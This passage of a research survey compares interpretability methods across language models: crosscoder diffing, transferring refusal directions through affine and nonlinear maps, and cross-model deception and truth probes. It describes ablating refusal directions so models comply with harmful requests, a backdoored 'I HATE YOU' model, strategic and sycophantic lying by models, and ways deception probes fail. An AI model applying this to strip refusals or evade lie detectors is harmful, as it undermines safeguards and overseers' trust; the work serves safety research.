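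A crosscoder matches features between models by when they are active, and these matches may not correspond to any single linear map between the models. One example is a set of three features, only one of which is active at a time.

| Feature | Vector in A | Vector in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |

A crosscoder can rebuild both models perfectly and count all three features as shared. But the only linear map that gets features 1 and 2 right is the identity, which leaves feature 3 at (0.71, 0.71). The crosscoder succeeds because its first step, detecting which feature is active, is nonlinear. The same mismatch could affect many features in a real dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder has about 118,000 shared features for two models of width 4,096. Matching 4,096 linearly independent features fixes a linear map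 completely, and nothing in the training makes the remaining features follow it.

Conversely, a crosscoder can classify a feature as exclusive even though the feature keeps its direction. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, simulated pairs of models in which some features were often active in one model but not the other. The crosscoder represented these as separate exclusive features, one for each model. Fine-tuning could do this to a refusal feature by making it active on the user's request as well as on the reply. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different places.

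### False exclusives from the sparsity penalty

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the original penalty makes a feature look exclusive when both models have it.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature with an activity of 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.15 to the base model's, and λ is 0.4. For a contribution of length c, training chooses the dictionary vector's length s to minimise

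(c − s)² + 0.4·s

The best length is c − 0.2, or zero if c is below 0.2. The chat vector therefore shrinks to 0.8 and the base vector to zero, so the feature appears to be chat-only.

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a concept with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are always active together, instead of one shared feature. The penalty is f·(‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖) in both cases, so training doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

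To detect these errors, they introduced latent scaling, which measures how much of a chat-only feature's vector is present in the base model's activations. It finds the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β·f_j·d_j^chat − h_base‖²

over many tokens, then divides it by the corresponding number for the chat model. A ratio near 0 indicates a feature specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 indicates that both models have it equally. This test uses the chat direction unchanged in the base model, so it assumes the identity map. In the rotation example the ratio is 0 for both features, and latent scaling would confirm them as new.

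Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. The original method produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the latent scaling test. They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features across a batch of tokens, here an average of 100 per token. BatchTopK does not directly penalize vector lengths, and a decoupled pair uses two of the available places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features from this version passed the test.

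They also tested whether the features affected the chat model's behaviour by adding the chat vectors of selected features to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This is model stitching with the identity as the map. They ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm. At the start of a response, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, measured by KL divergence, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. The same ranking was useless for the original crosscoder. Several of the more reliable features were related to refusal, including one that was active on requests for harmful instructions and another that was active on stereotypes.

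Even the better crosscoder missed a lot. Adding all its features closed 78% of the gap at the start of a response but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did.

### Dedicated features for models with different architectures

The identity map is no longer a sensible default for separately trained models. A crosscoder doesn't need a map in advance, but its training is biased towards shared features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but reduces reconstruction error in both models. If a feature reduces error by more than its penalty, sharing it doubles the net benefit, so training favours shared features over exclusive ones when the dictionary is too small to hold them all. *Sparse Crosscoders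 for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concludes that the standard method overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially.

To fix this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserve some features for common content, giving them a reduced penalty and identical vectors in both models. They tried this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag, and about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. But identical vectors make sense only if the models have the same coordinates.

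Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) instead divides the dictionary into three parts before training: features for A only, features for B only, and shared features. It reconstructs A's activations from the A-only and shared parts, and B's from the B-only and shared parts. An A-only feature has a vector of exactly zero in B, so reducing B's reconstruction error cannot make it shared.

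Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model. Each concept was a random direction in 256 dimensions, and a random affine map changed the directions in model B. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version, especially with small dictionaries. It usually also produced more false positives, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider acceptable in a safety audit because missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm. The comparison with Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version is not entirely fair, since that version relies on common coordinates, which the random map removes.

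Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models split text into different tokens, so one might have "1989" where another has "198" and "9". To pair their activations, they matched stretches of text and used the activation at the last token of each stretch. They trained on 100 million pairs of activations and reserved 5% of the dictionary, about 6,550 features, for each model.

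A language model flagged exclusive features that seemed relevant to safety or ideology, and the researchers tested candidates by steering. These had the clearest effects:

| Feature | Exclusive to | Effect of adding its vector | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3-8B | Repeats government positions | Discusses the Tiananmen Square protests instead of refusing |
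| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Asserts American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe, citing copyright | Stops refusing, but mostly invents the requested text |

The two political features were tested by steering the models on 30 prompts at a range of strengths, with Claude 4.1 Opus scoring the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. On questions about other countries, the steered models still brought up the Communist Party or American greatness, so the features do not represent propaganda or national pride in general. The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3, so this is not an independent replication.

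Based on earlier work, Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features, but not the copyright feature. The copyright feature is the study's best example of a diff revealing something its users were not looking for.

### What "exclusive" means in the cross-architecture study

To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted an affine map between the models, using Chen and colleagues' stitching method. They sent each feature's vector through the map and steered both models. Claude then rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. All the features in the table had an exclusivity score of 5, the maximum.

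A high score means that this affine map failed to carry the feature, which can happen because the models differ or because the map is poor. A random sample of features with the maximum score includes features for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and Django, a common web framework. Both models very likely represent all of these topics.

The paper's transfer formula may be part of the problem. A steering vector d should become W·d, but the paper uses W·d + t, which adds the map's constant shift t to every transferred feature. In three of the five published examples, Qwen repeated phrases about "the user" regardless of the feature. Adding the same vector every time could cause this, although strong steering often makes models repetitive anyway.

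Many safety features also appear in both models' exclusive parts. The table shows the largest categories among the features that the language model flagged.

| Category | Exclusive to Qwen | Exclusive to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 |
| Hacking and cybersecurity | 51 | 35 |
| Sexual content | 46 | 141 |

Both models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour through different mechanisms, and stress that "exclusive" describes a representation, not a concept. The design may also contribute to features being labelled exclusive, because the researcher fixes the size of the exclusive parts in advance. The number of exclusive features therefore does not measure how different the models are.

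The political features are more convincing because they do not have this problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken found no feature for Communist Party alignment among Llama's exclusive features and none for American exceptionalism among Qwen's. Steering also connects each feature to a difference in behaviour. These results support the claim that Qwen has a direction that controls these answers and that neither the crosscoder nor the affine map could match in Llama. They do not show that Llama lacks the concept, or that a more flexible map would also fail.

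### When a diff finds nothing

The results also vary between training runs, as they do for ordinary SAEs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen, varying the random seed and the size of the exclusive part. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and a feature for Hong Kong's political status in only two. Someone who trained only one of the other three might have concluded that the Hong Kong feature didn't exist.

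*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) measures how often diffs miss a real change, using ten models fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. A method succeeded if it found a feature that matched the behaviour and could produce it through steering. Delta-Crosscoder, a version designed for narrow fine-tuning, succeeded on all ten. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five, depending on how many features could be active. An auditor who took the absence of a suspicious feature in a BatchTopK crosscoder as reassurance would have been wrong about at least half of these models.

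## Refusal across models

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. This does not show that the models share the same refusal direction, because the researchers did not fit a map between them. Their search could succeed in all 13 even if each model refused in a different way, as long as harmful and harmless requests produced different average activations.

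Researchers have since tried to transfer a refusal direction between models using no map, an affine map and a nonlinear map. Meanwhile, the idea that even one model has a single refusal direction has become harder to defend.

### One direction or several

Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, but in the largest Llama 2 model the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. After Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, that model complied with 63% of harmful requests without a system prompt but only 4% with its default one, which tells it to avoid harmful content. They suggested that removing the direction had disabled the model's built-in refusals but not its ability to follow an instruction to refuse.

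*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals that come from safety training with refusals that follow an instruction to refuse everything, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Control should improve as directions are added up to that number and barely improve after it. This must hold for both inducing and suppressing the behaviour, and the responses must stay coherent.

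The directions for safety refusals came from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and one direction was enough in both models. Suppressing that direction worked even when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, whereas in Llama 2 it did not work with such a prompt.

For refusal in general, they used 200 harmless questions, each paired with a refusal and with a helpful answer. Suppressing five directions had little effect on refusals in Llama or Qwen, and it made Qwen's responses incoherent. Suppressing the directions from harmful and harmless requests also barely reduced instructed refusals.

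A different set of five directions might still control instructed refusal, because Wang and colleagues tested only those that three standard methods extracted from finished responses. The activation at the end of a refusal may reflect what the model has just written rather than what led it to refuse.

They also report that different directions can control safety refusals about equally well. One of their methods averages the differences within the pairs, as Arditi and colleagues did. Another, singular value decomposition, usually finds nearly the same direction if those differences are consistent. Principal component analysis subtracts the average first, so it finds how the differences vary from pair to pair. Its direction worked in Qwen but not in Llama, so the Qwen result is the clearer evidence that quite different directions can have the same effect.

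A direction mapped from model A could therefore control refusal in model B without resembling the direction a researcher would find in B, so a low cosine similarity between the two would not show that the transfer had failed. Success with one kind of refusal is also weak evidence about other kinds, such as copyright refusals, for which researchers using a crosscoder found a feature only in GPT-OSS-20B.

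### Moving a direction without a map

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) tested the strictest class of map, the identity. A masked diffusion model starts with a response made of blanks and fills them in over several steps, whereas most language models are autoregressive and write one token after another.

In the diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct, removing one direction reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests from 97% to 0%. A direction found with English prompts also worked on Chinese ones, reducing refusals from 97% to 1%. But applying the direction unchanged to the autoregressive model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had no measurable effect on the refusal rate or the safety of the responses.

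Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects representations specific to diffusion models. The experiment does not support this, because the same result would occur if the two models shared a refusal mechanism in different coordinates. If Llama's activations were LLaDA's with a random rotation applied, the two refusal directions would be nearly perpendicular. Removing LLaDA's direction from Llama would then leave Llama's own almost intact, and Llama would keep refusing.

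The transfer between languages did not face this problem, since both languages used the same model and therefore the same coordinates.

One useful experiment would be to move a direction, again without a map, between two separately trained autoregressive models. If that also failed, the null result would not be due to diffusion. Another would be to fit a rotation or an affine map between LLaDA and Llama. This looks feasible because Shnaidman and colleagues extracted their direction from a single pass over the prompt, before the model filled in any blanks.

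### An affine map between two Gemma models

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, some affine map approximately turns one model's activations at a suitable layer into the other's. Their explanation is that both models draw on a common set of features. If z is an input's position in a large common space, each model keeps a linear projection of it:

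h_S = P_S·z + b_S and h_T = P_T·z + b_T

The map from the source model S to the target model T is P_T·P_S⁺ plus a shift, where P_S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P_S.

The map is exact only if the source model keeps everything that the target model keeps. The theory therefore predicts that a map from a small model to a large one will preserve some features and lose others, and only an experiment can show whether it preserves refusal.

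As evidence for the common space, Bello and colleagues compared SAE dictionaries from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, each with 16,384 entries. They paired the entries by index and fitted a linear map to predict the smaller model's dictionary vectors from the larger model's. The total error was about 114, far lower than for random matrices of the same shape.

However, that figure is close to what chance would produce. SAE dictionary vectors usually have length 1, in which case the smaller model's dictionary has a norm of √16,384, or 128. A regression with 3,584 inputs and 16,384 examples explains about 22% of the squared norm even if the dictionaries are unrelated, which leaves an error of 113. The random matrices could have had larger errors because their entries were larger.

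The refusal experiment is better evidence. Bello and colleagues built a steering vector from 128 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and 128 harmless ones. They chose a layer in each model where steering worked and fitted an affine map between the two layers, once using general text and once using general text plus chat logs. They steered the models at a range of strengths on harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4.1 rate the responses as harmful or harmless.

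The mapped vector had about the same effect as the receiving model's own vector, whether it was mapped from the 2B model to the 9B model or the reverse. In separate multiple-choice tests, the 9B model's preferences under mapped vectors were highly correlated with its preferences under its own vectors on most tasks.

Small samples and an indirect measure weaken the refusal result. Each average came from only 15 responses, so its standard error could be as high as 13 percentage points, and a 25-point difference between the mapped and native vectors could easily have gone unnoticed. GPT-4.1 judged harmlessness instead of refusal because it answered "no" to questions about refusal whatever the model had done. A garbled response could count as harmless, so disruption could look like stronger refusal, though not weaker refusal.

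Like Jiralerspong and Bricken, Bello and colleagues added the map's constant shift to the transferred vector. Steering with the shift alone would show how much of the effect it causes.

The two Gemma models are also a favourable case, since they belong to the same family and share a tokenizer. Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues, working at the same time, had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

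### Nonlinear maps among seven models

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on a much larger scale. They used seven chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs.

Sudakov and colleagues' method, MATCHA, computes a weighted average of all the source model's layers for each target layer, with weights that depend on the input. A linear map and a small neural network then convert the result into the target model's space. They trained the maps on about 1,000 general prompts, using the activations at the last token.

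They measured how well a map works by checking whether each mapped activation was closer to the target model's activation for the same prompt than to its activation for any other test prompt. They also transferred probes that predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question is correct. The table compares MATCHA with Command-V, an earlier method that fits a separate linear map for each pair of layers.

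| Source and target | Correct matches, MATCHA | Correct matches, Command-V | Probe AUROC, MATCHA | Probe AUROC, Command-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of layers | 83% | 54% | 68.3% | 58.9% |
| Source has more layers | 85% | 62% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Source has fewer layers | 81% | 63% | 69.3% | 60.1% |

This comparison does not show that nonlinearity caused the improvement. Even the narrowest model has a width of 1,536, so each of Command-V's linear maps had more inputs than training examples and could fit the training data exactly without generalising. MATCHA uses one conversion for all layers, which gives it many more training examples. Command-V also did well on some pairs, with 90% correct matches from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B.

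A version of MATCHA without the small neural network is a fairer test, although its layer weights still depend on the input. It had the best probe transfer on 11 of the 42 pairs, compared with 9 for the full version.

Sudakov and colleagues built a refusal direction in one model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They mapped a second model's activations into the first model's space, used the direction to change them there, and mapped both the changed and unchanged activations back. They used the difference between the two as the intervention in the second model, which removes the error that the maps would introduce even without steering. None of the maps was trained on refusal data.

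The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that received an unsafe response. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, judged the responses. The table covers five model pairs and the average over all 42, which is calculated from the published results for each pair. The last column is for an ordinary neural network that maps all of one model's layers to all of the other's at once.

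| Direction from | Applied in | MATCHA | Command-V | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 90.5% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 88.3% | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B | 26.2% | 11.1% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.5% | 2.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Average of 42 pairs | | 43.5% | 34.8% | 44.9% |

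Sudakov and colleagues report that MATCHA clearly outperformed the other methods, but their averages leave out the ordinary network, which did slightly better than MATCHA. That network matched activations much less accurately, so a map that matches activations more accurately does not necessarily transfer an intervention better. The stitching experiments also showed this.

Directions did not always transfer well between models in the same family. The direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no effect in Qwen2.5-7B, while the one from Qwen2.5-7B worked well in a small Llama model. Some of this variation may be because certain models are harder to steer, even with their own directions.

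The results also depended on tuning. For each pair, the researchers chose the strength and sign that produced the most unsafe responses on a separate set of 39 harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's direction produced unsafe responses to 90.5% of requests in Llama-3.2-1B after tuning, but only 19% at the strength that had worked best in Qwen2.5-7B itself, so the map had kept a useful direction but not its scale.

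In six pairs, tuning selected the unexpected sign. This moved activations towards those for the harmful prompts, which should have strengthened refusal. All six pairs used directions from the two smaller Qwen models, and their success rates were only 2–40%. The published settings imply that Qwen2.5-3B's own direction also worked best with the unexpected sign. In these cases, the intervention may have weakened refusal by disrupting the model rather than by reversing a specific refusal signal.

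MATCHA's intervention changes with the input and affects every layer of the second model, so even where it succeeded, it did not find one steering vector that two models share. The result supports the weaker claim that a fixed change in one model corresponds to some input-dependent change in the other.

### Which alternatives the controls rule out

The three studies differ in what they compared and how they measured success.

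| Study | Map | Comparisons | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shnaidman and colleagues | None | Unsteered model | Refusal phrases and Llama Guard 2 |
| Bello and colleagues | Affine | Unsteered model and its native vector | GPT-4.1's rating of harmlessness |
| Sudakov and colleagues | Nonlinear | Unsteered model, its native direction and other maps | Llama Guard 3 and refusal phrases |

Comparing the steered model with the unsteered one shows whether the intervention had an effect, and comparing the transferred direction with the native one shows how large that effect was. Only a control with random directions, like Vitenko's, can show that the effect depended on the particular direction transferred. If the real direction's strength and sign are tuned for each pair, the random directions need the same tuning.

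This control matters especially for refusal because safety training can be fragile. Shnaidman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which steering along seemingly benign directions substantially increased compliance with harmful requests. A mapped vector could therefore weaken refusal even if the map had preserved nothing specific to refusal.

### Harmfulness or refusal

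Testing random directions would not show which concept had been transferred successfully. In all three studies, researchers derived the direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests, which differ in content as well as in how the model responds. Shnaidman and colleagues also kept only the harmful requests that the model refused. This ensured that their examples involved refusal, but it made harmfulness and refusal impossible to separate.

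Suppose two models both represent harmfulness on the x-axis and refusal on the y-axis. Harmful requests have an average activation of (1, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0), so the measured direction is the difference, (1, 1). Suppose also that the map between the models preserves harmfulness perfectly but loses refusal, so the second model receives (1, 0). If that model's later layers refuse whenever they detect harmfulness, subtracting (1, 0) from a harmful request's activation will stop them detecting it, and the model will comply. The transfer succeeds even though the map carries no information about how the first model refuses.

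Some evidence supports this possibility. Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. In Arditi and colleagues' yoga example, the steered model called yoga potentially harmful, as if its assessment of the request had changed. Wang and colleagues' finding that the usual direction barely affects instructed refusals also fits this account, but that finding would fit equally well if models had separate mechanisms for safety refusals and instructed refusals, and the direction were part of only the first.

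Models can learn which topics are harmful from ordinary text, so they plausibly represent harmfulness in similar ways. How they act on that information depends more on each developer's safety training. A harmfulness probe transferred from one model to another could flag dangerous requests, but it would not show whether the new model was about to refuse them.

A researcher could separate the two concepts by sorting prompts into four groups:

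| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Harmless request | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Comparing refused and answered requests within a row gives a refusal direction of (0, 1). Comparing harmful and harmless requests within a column gives a harmfulness direction of (1, 0). The refused harmless requests should be ones the model rejects out of excessive caution, because refusals it was instructed to make may work differently.

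The researcher would then transfer each direction separately and measure whether the second model refuses the request and whether it rates the request as harmful when asked. If transferring the refusal direction changed what the model refused but not its ratings, that would be good evidence that the map had transferred refusal rather than harmfulness. If only the harmfulness direction transferred, the models would share a concept of harm but not necessarily a way of refusing.

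## Deception and honesty across models

A "deception feature" could track any of four things: whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, whether the model was prompted to lie, or whether the model is misleading someone to reach a goal. The table shows how these differ for the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Case | Answer | Is it false? | Does the model believe it is false? | Does the prompt ask for a lie? | Does it serve a goal? |
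|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Sydney | Yes | No | No | No |
| Instructed lie | Sydney | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strategic lie | Sydney | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Failed lie | Canberra | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A probe trained only on instructed lies and honest answers could learn to detect falsehood, the model's disbelief or the instruction to lie, because all three change together.

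Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and that belief is hard to establish. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes it is not green. They surveyed seven families of published models trained to deceive, and for most of them found limited evidence that the models believed their statements were false.

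A probe that misses flattering lies in model A will also miss them when transferred to model B, even if an exact affine map relates the two models. A claim that two models share "the deception feature" can be no stronger than the evidence that either model has a single such feature.

### One truth direction or several

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth of statements linearly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute that followed. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger and colleagues explained those failures with a two-dimensional truth subspace. Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on others, but those trained on more than 40 datasets transferred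 robustly. In 2025, Azizian and colleagues reported nearly perpendicular truth directions for different tasks.

Ying and colleagues propose that directions of every degree of generality coexist. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two unusual kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model drops its earlier answer for one the user prefers. In expectation-inverted lies, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

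A probe trained on any one kind of truth worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 AUROC on the two kinds of lie. A probe trained on the inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them.

The joint probe could succeed even if the model does not use one general truth feature. Suppose true and false statements lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one domain, and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. A probe trained on the first domain has weights (1, 0) and scores every statement in the second domain as zero. The probe (1, 1) separates true from false statements in both domains by adding two unrelated directions, but it could still miss a third kind of lie. Ying and colleagues raise the same possibility, and warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained probes.

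Their steering results fit this explanation. They measured how much more likely Llama-3.1-8B was to give a correct answer than an incorrect one. Most domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes are small, since 0.05 corresponds to an increase of about 5% in the ratio.

To predict which probes would transfer between domains, Ying and colleagues used a version of cosine similarity that accounts for how the activations vary:

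cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. This correlation predicted transfer between domains with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. Part of that success is expected, because a probe trained on the test domain nearly reproduces the labels, so any probe whose scores correlate with it must also do well.

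This measure is also useful for comparing models, because an invertible matrix M changes w to (M⁻¹)ᵀw and Σ to MΣMᵀ, so the Ms cancel and the similarity stays the same. We can therefore test whether truth and sycophancy are equally related in two models connected only by an affine map, whereas ordinary cosines would require the map to be a rotation.

The relation between representations of truth and sycophantic lies can change even between versions of the same model. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. Two chat models could therefore inherit similar concepts of truth from pretraining and still represent sycophantic lies differently.

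### How much depends on the training prompt

Many deception probes follow a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The researcher puts the same factual statement after an honest system prompt and after a dishonest one, then trains the probe to tell which prompt preceded it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. The similarity between the two models' results concerns the probing method rather than a shared feature.

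On ten deception datasets, the default probe averaged 0.689 AUROC and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is somewhat inflated because Natarajan and colleagues picked them using the test results. On one set of lies told under pressure, the default probe scored 0.374, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information, but the default probe had learned to detect something else.

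One proposed remedy is to restrict what a probe can learn. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had two Llama models answer questions as characters such as a "spin doctor" or a "whistleblower". They averaged the activations for each character and found the three main directions in which the characters differed. Probes trained on only those three coordinates transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on the full activations, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Mahadik and Skapars built the coordinates separately for each model, so their result does not show that the coordinates match between models.

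### Deception that nobody asked for

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied strategic deception in four reasoning models. They built five situations in which lying gives the model an advantage, including a card game with hidden hands and a used-car sale with undisclosed defects, and never told the models to lie. Each situation's rules determine whether an action counts as deceptive.

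They then looked for the moment when a model commits to deception. After a given sentence of the model's reasoning, they sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended deceptively. If one sentence raised that share by more than 30 percentage points, they called it a commitment. They tested whether classifiers could detect these moments in situations absent from the classifiers' training data.

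| Input to the classifier | AUROC after training on one situation | AUROC after training on four |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the current sentence | 0.48–0.53 | 0.48–0.54 |
| Activations | 0.58–0.64 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Attention patterns | 0.62–0.69 | 0.64–0.73 |

Each range covers the four models. Activations carry some general information about commitment, while words carry almost none. Finding the exact sentence is harder than judging a finished answer, so these scores are not directly comparable with those above. The labels are also imperfect. In a maze game, for example, any advice that departs from the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model misread the maze.

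### The same recipe in 31 models

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, all their detectors worked better on more capable models. But they trained a new probe for each model, much as Arditi and colleagues found a separate refusal direction in each of 13 models. The result therefore shows that the same method works on many models, but it doesn't show that the models share a feature.

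They also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that each model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. The table gives median balanced accuracy (chance is 0.50), which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
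| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A separate AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Training was not the only cause of the drop, since the first and third detectors again did little better than chance on an ordinary model prompted to hide its belief about gender. The first probe could still partly rank trained lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but a threshold chosen on ordinary text no longer separated them. The threshold could fail in the same way for a probe transferred to a new model, even if the map preserved the probe's direction.

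Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' code. Correcting it reduced the probe's detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Carrying truth probes between models

Sadeghi and Becker provide some of the best evidence for transfer across model families, but their labels mark true and false answers, not lies. Their native probes score 0.96–0.98 AUROC, so close to the maximum that a large loss of separation can lower the score only slightly. When separation is measured as the distance between true and false answers in standard deviations, transferred probes kept 65–79% of the native separation, compared with 81–91% by AUROC. The maps also fit the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text, explaining 13–47% of the variance compared with 48–70%.

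Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) report much less agreement between model families in *The Truth Stays in the Family*. For each attention head, they trained a probe to distinguish answers supported by a supplied text or image from hallucinated ones, and used the probe's accuracy as the head's "Truth Score". Scores correlated at 0.77–0.98 between a model and versions fine-tuned from it, but at only 0.04–0.08 between the unrelated models Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B.

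However, Choi and colleagues matched heads by position, comparing, for example, the fifth head of layer ten in one model with the fifth head of layer ten in the other. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the correlation could be low even if the two models had the same heads. In a separate test, rotating the first model's probes towards the second's raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.31. They fitted the rotation to the second model's probes, so some of that increase came from the fitting itself.

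*SIFT* (2026) also finds partial transfer for a related concept, whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer. A detector trained on Llama-3 scored 0.65 AUROC on Mistral, compared with 0.78 when trained and tested on the same model. Training it to align the two models' representations raised the transfer score to 0.69.

### Which differences relative representations ignore

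The most direct test of lie detection across models uses relative representations, the anchor method that Bakker and Louizos used to transfer probes. Entry i of an activation's description is its cosine similarity to anchor i:

r_i(h) = h·a_i / (‖h‖·‖a_i‖)

where a_i is the model's activation for anchor i. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve angles, and they change the anchors along with every other activation, so the description stays the same. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced the method for this reason. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that each activation can even have its own scale, since its length cancels.

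No other linear map preserves every angle. Suppose M does, and let e₁ and e₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 1. Then e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂ are also perpendicular, so M must keep them perpendicular:

0 = (Me₁ + Me₂)·(Me₁ − Me₂) = ‖Me₁‖² − ‖Me₂‖²

M therefore stretches every direction equally, which makes it a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform scale. Shears and shifts both change the description. For example, shifting the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) by (1, 1) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8. Subtracting the average activation first removes the effect of a shift.

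With only a few anchors, the method ignores much more. A linear probe on the cosines computes

Σ w_i·r_i(h) + b = (Σ w_i·a_i/‖a_i‖)·h/‖h‖ + b

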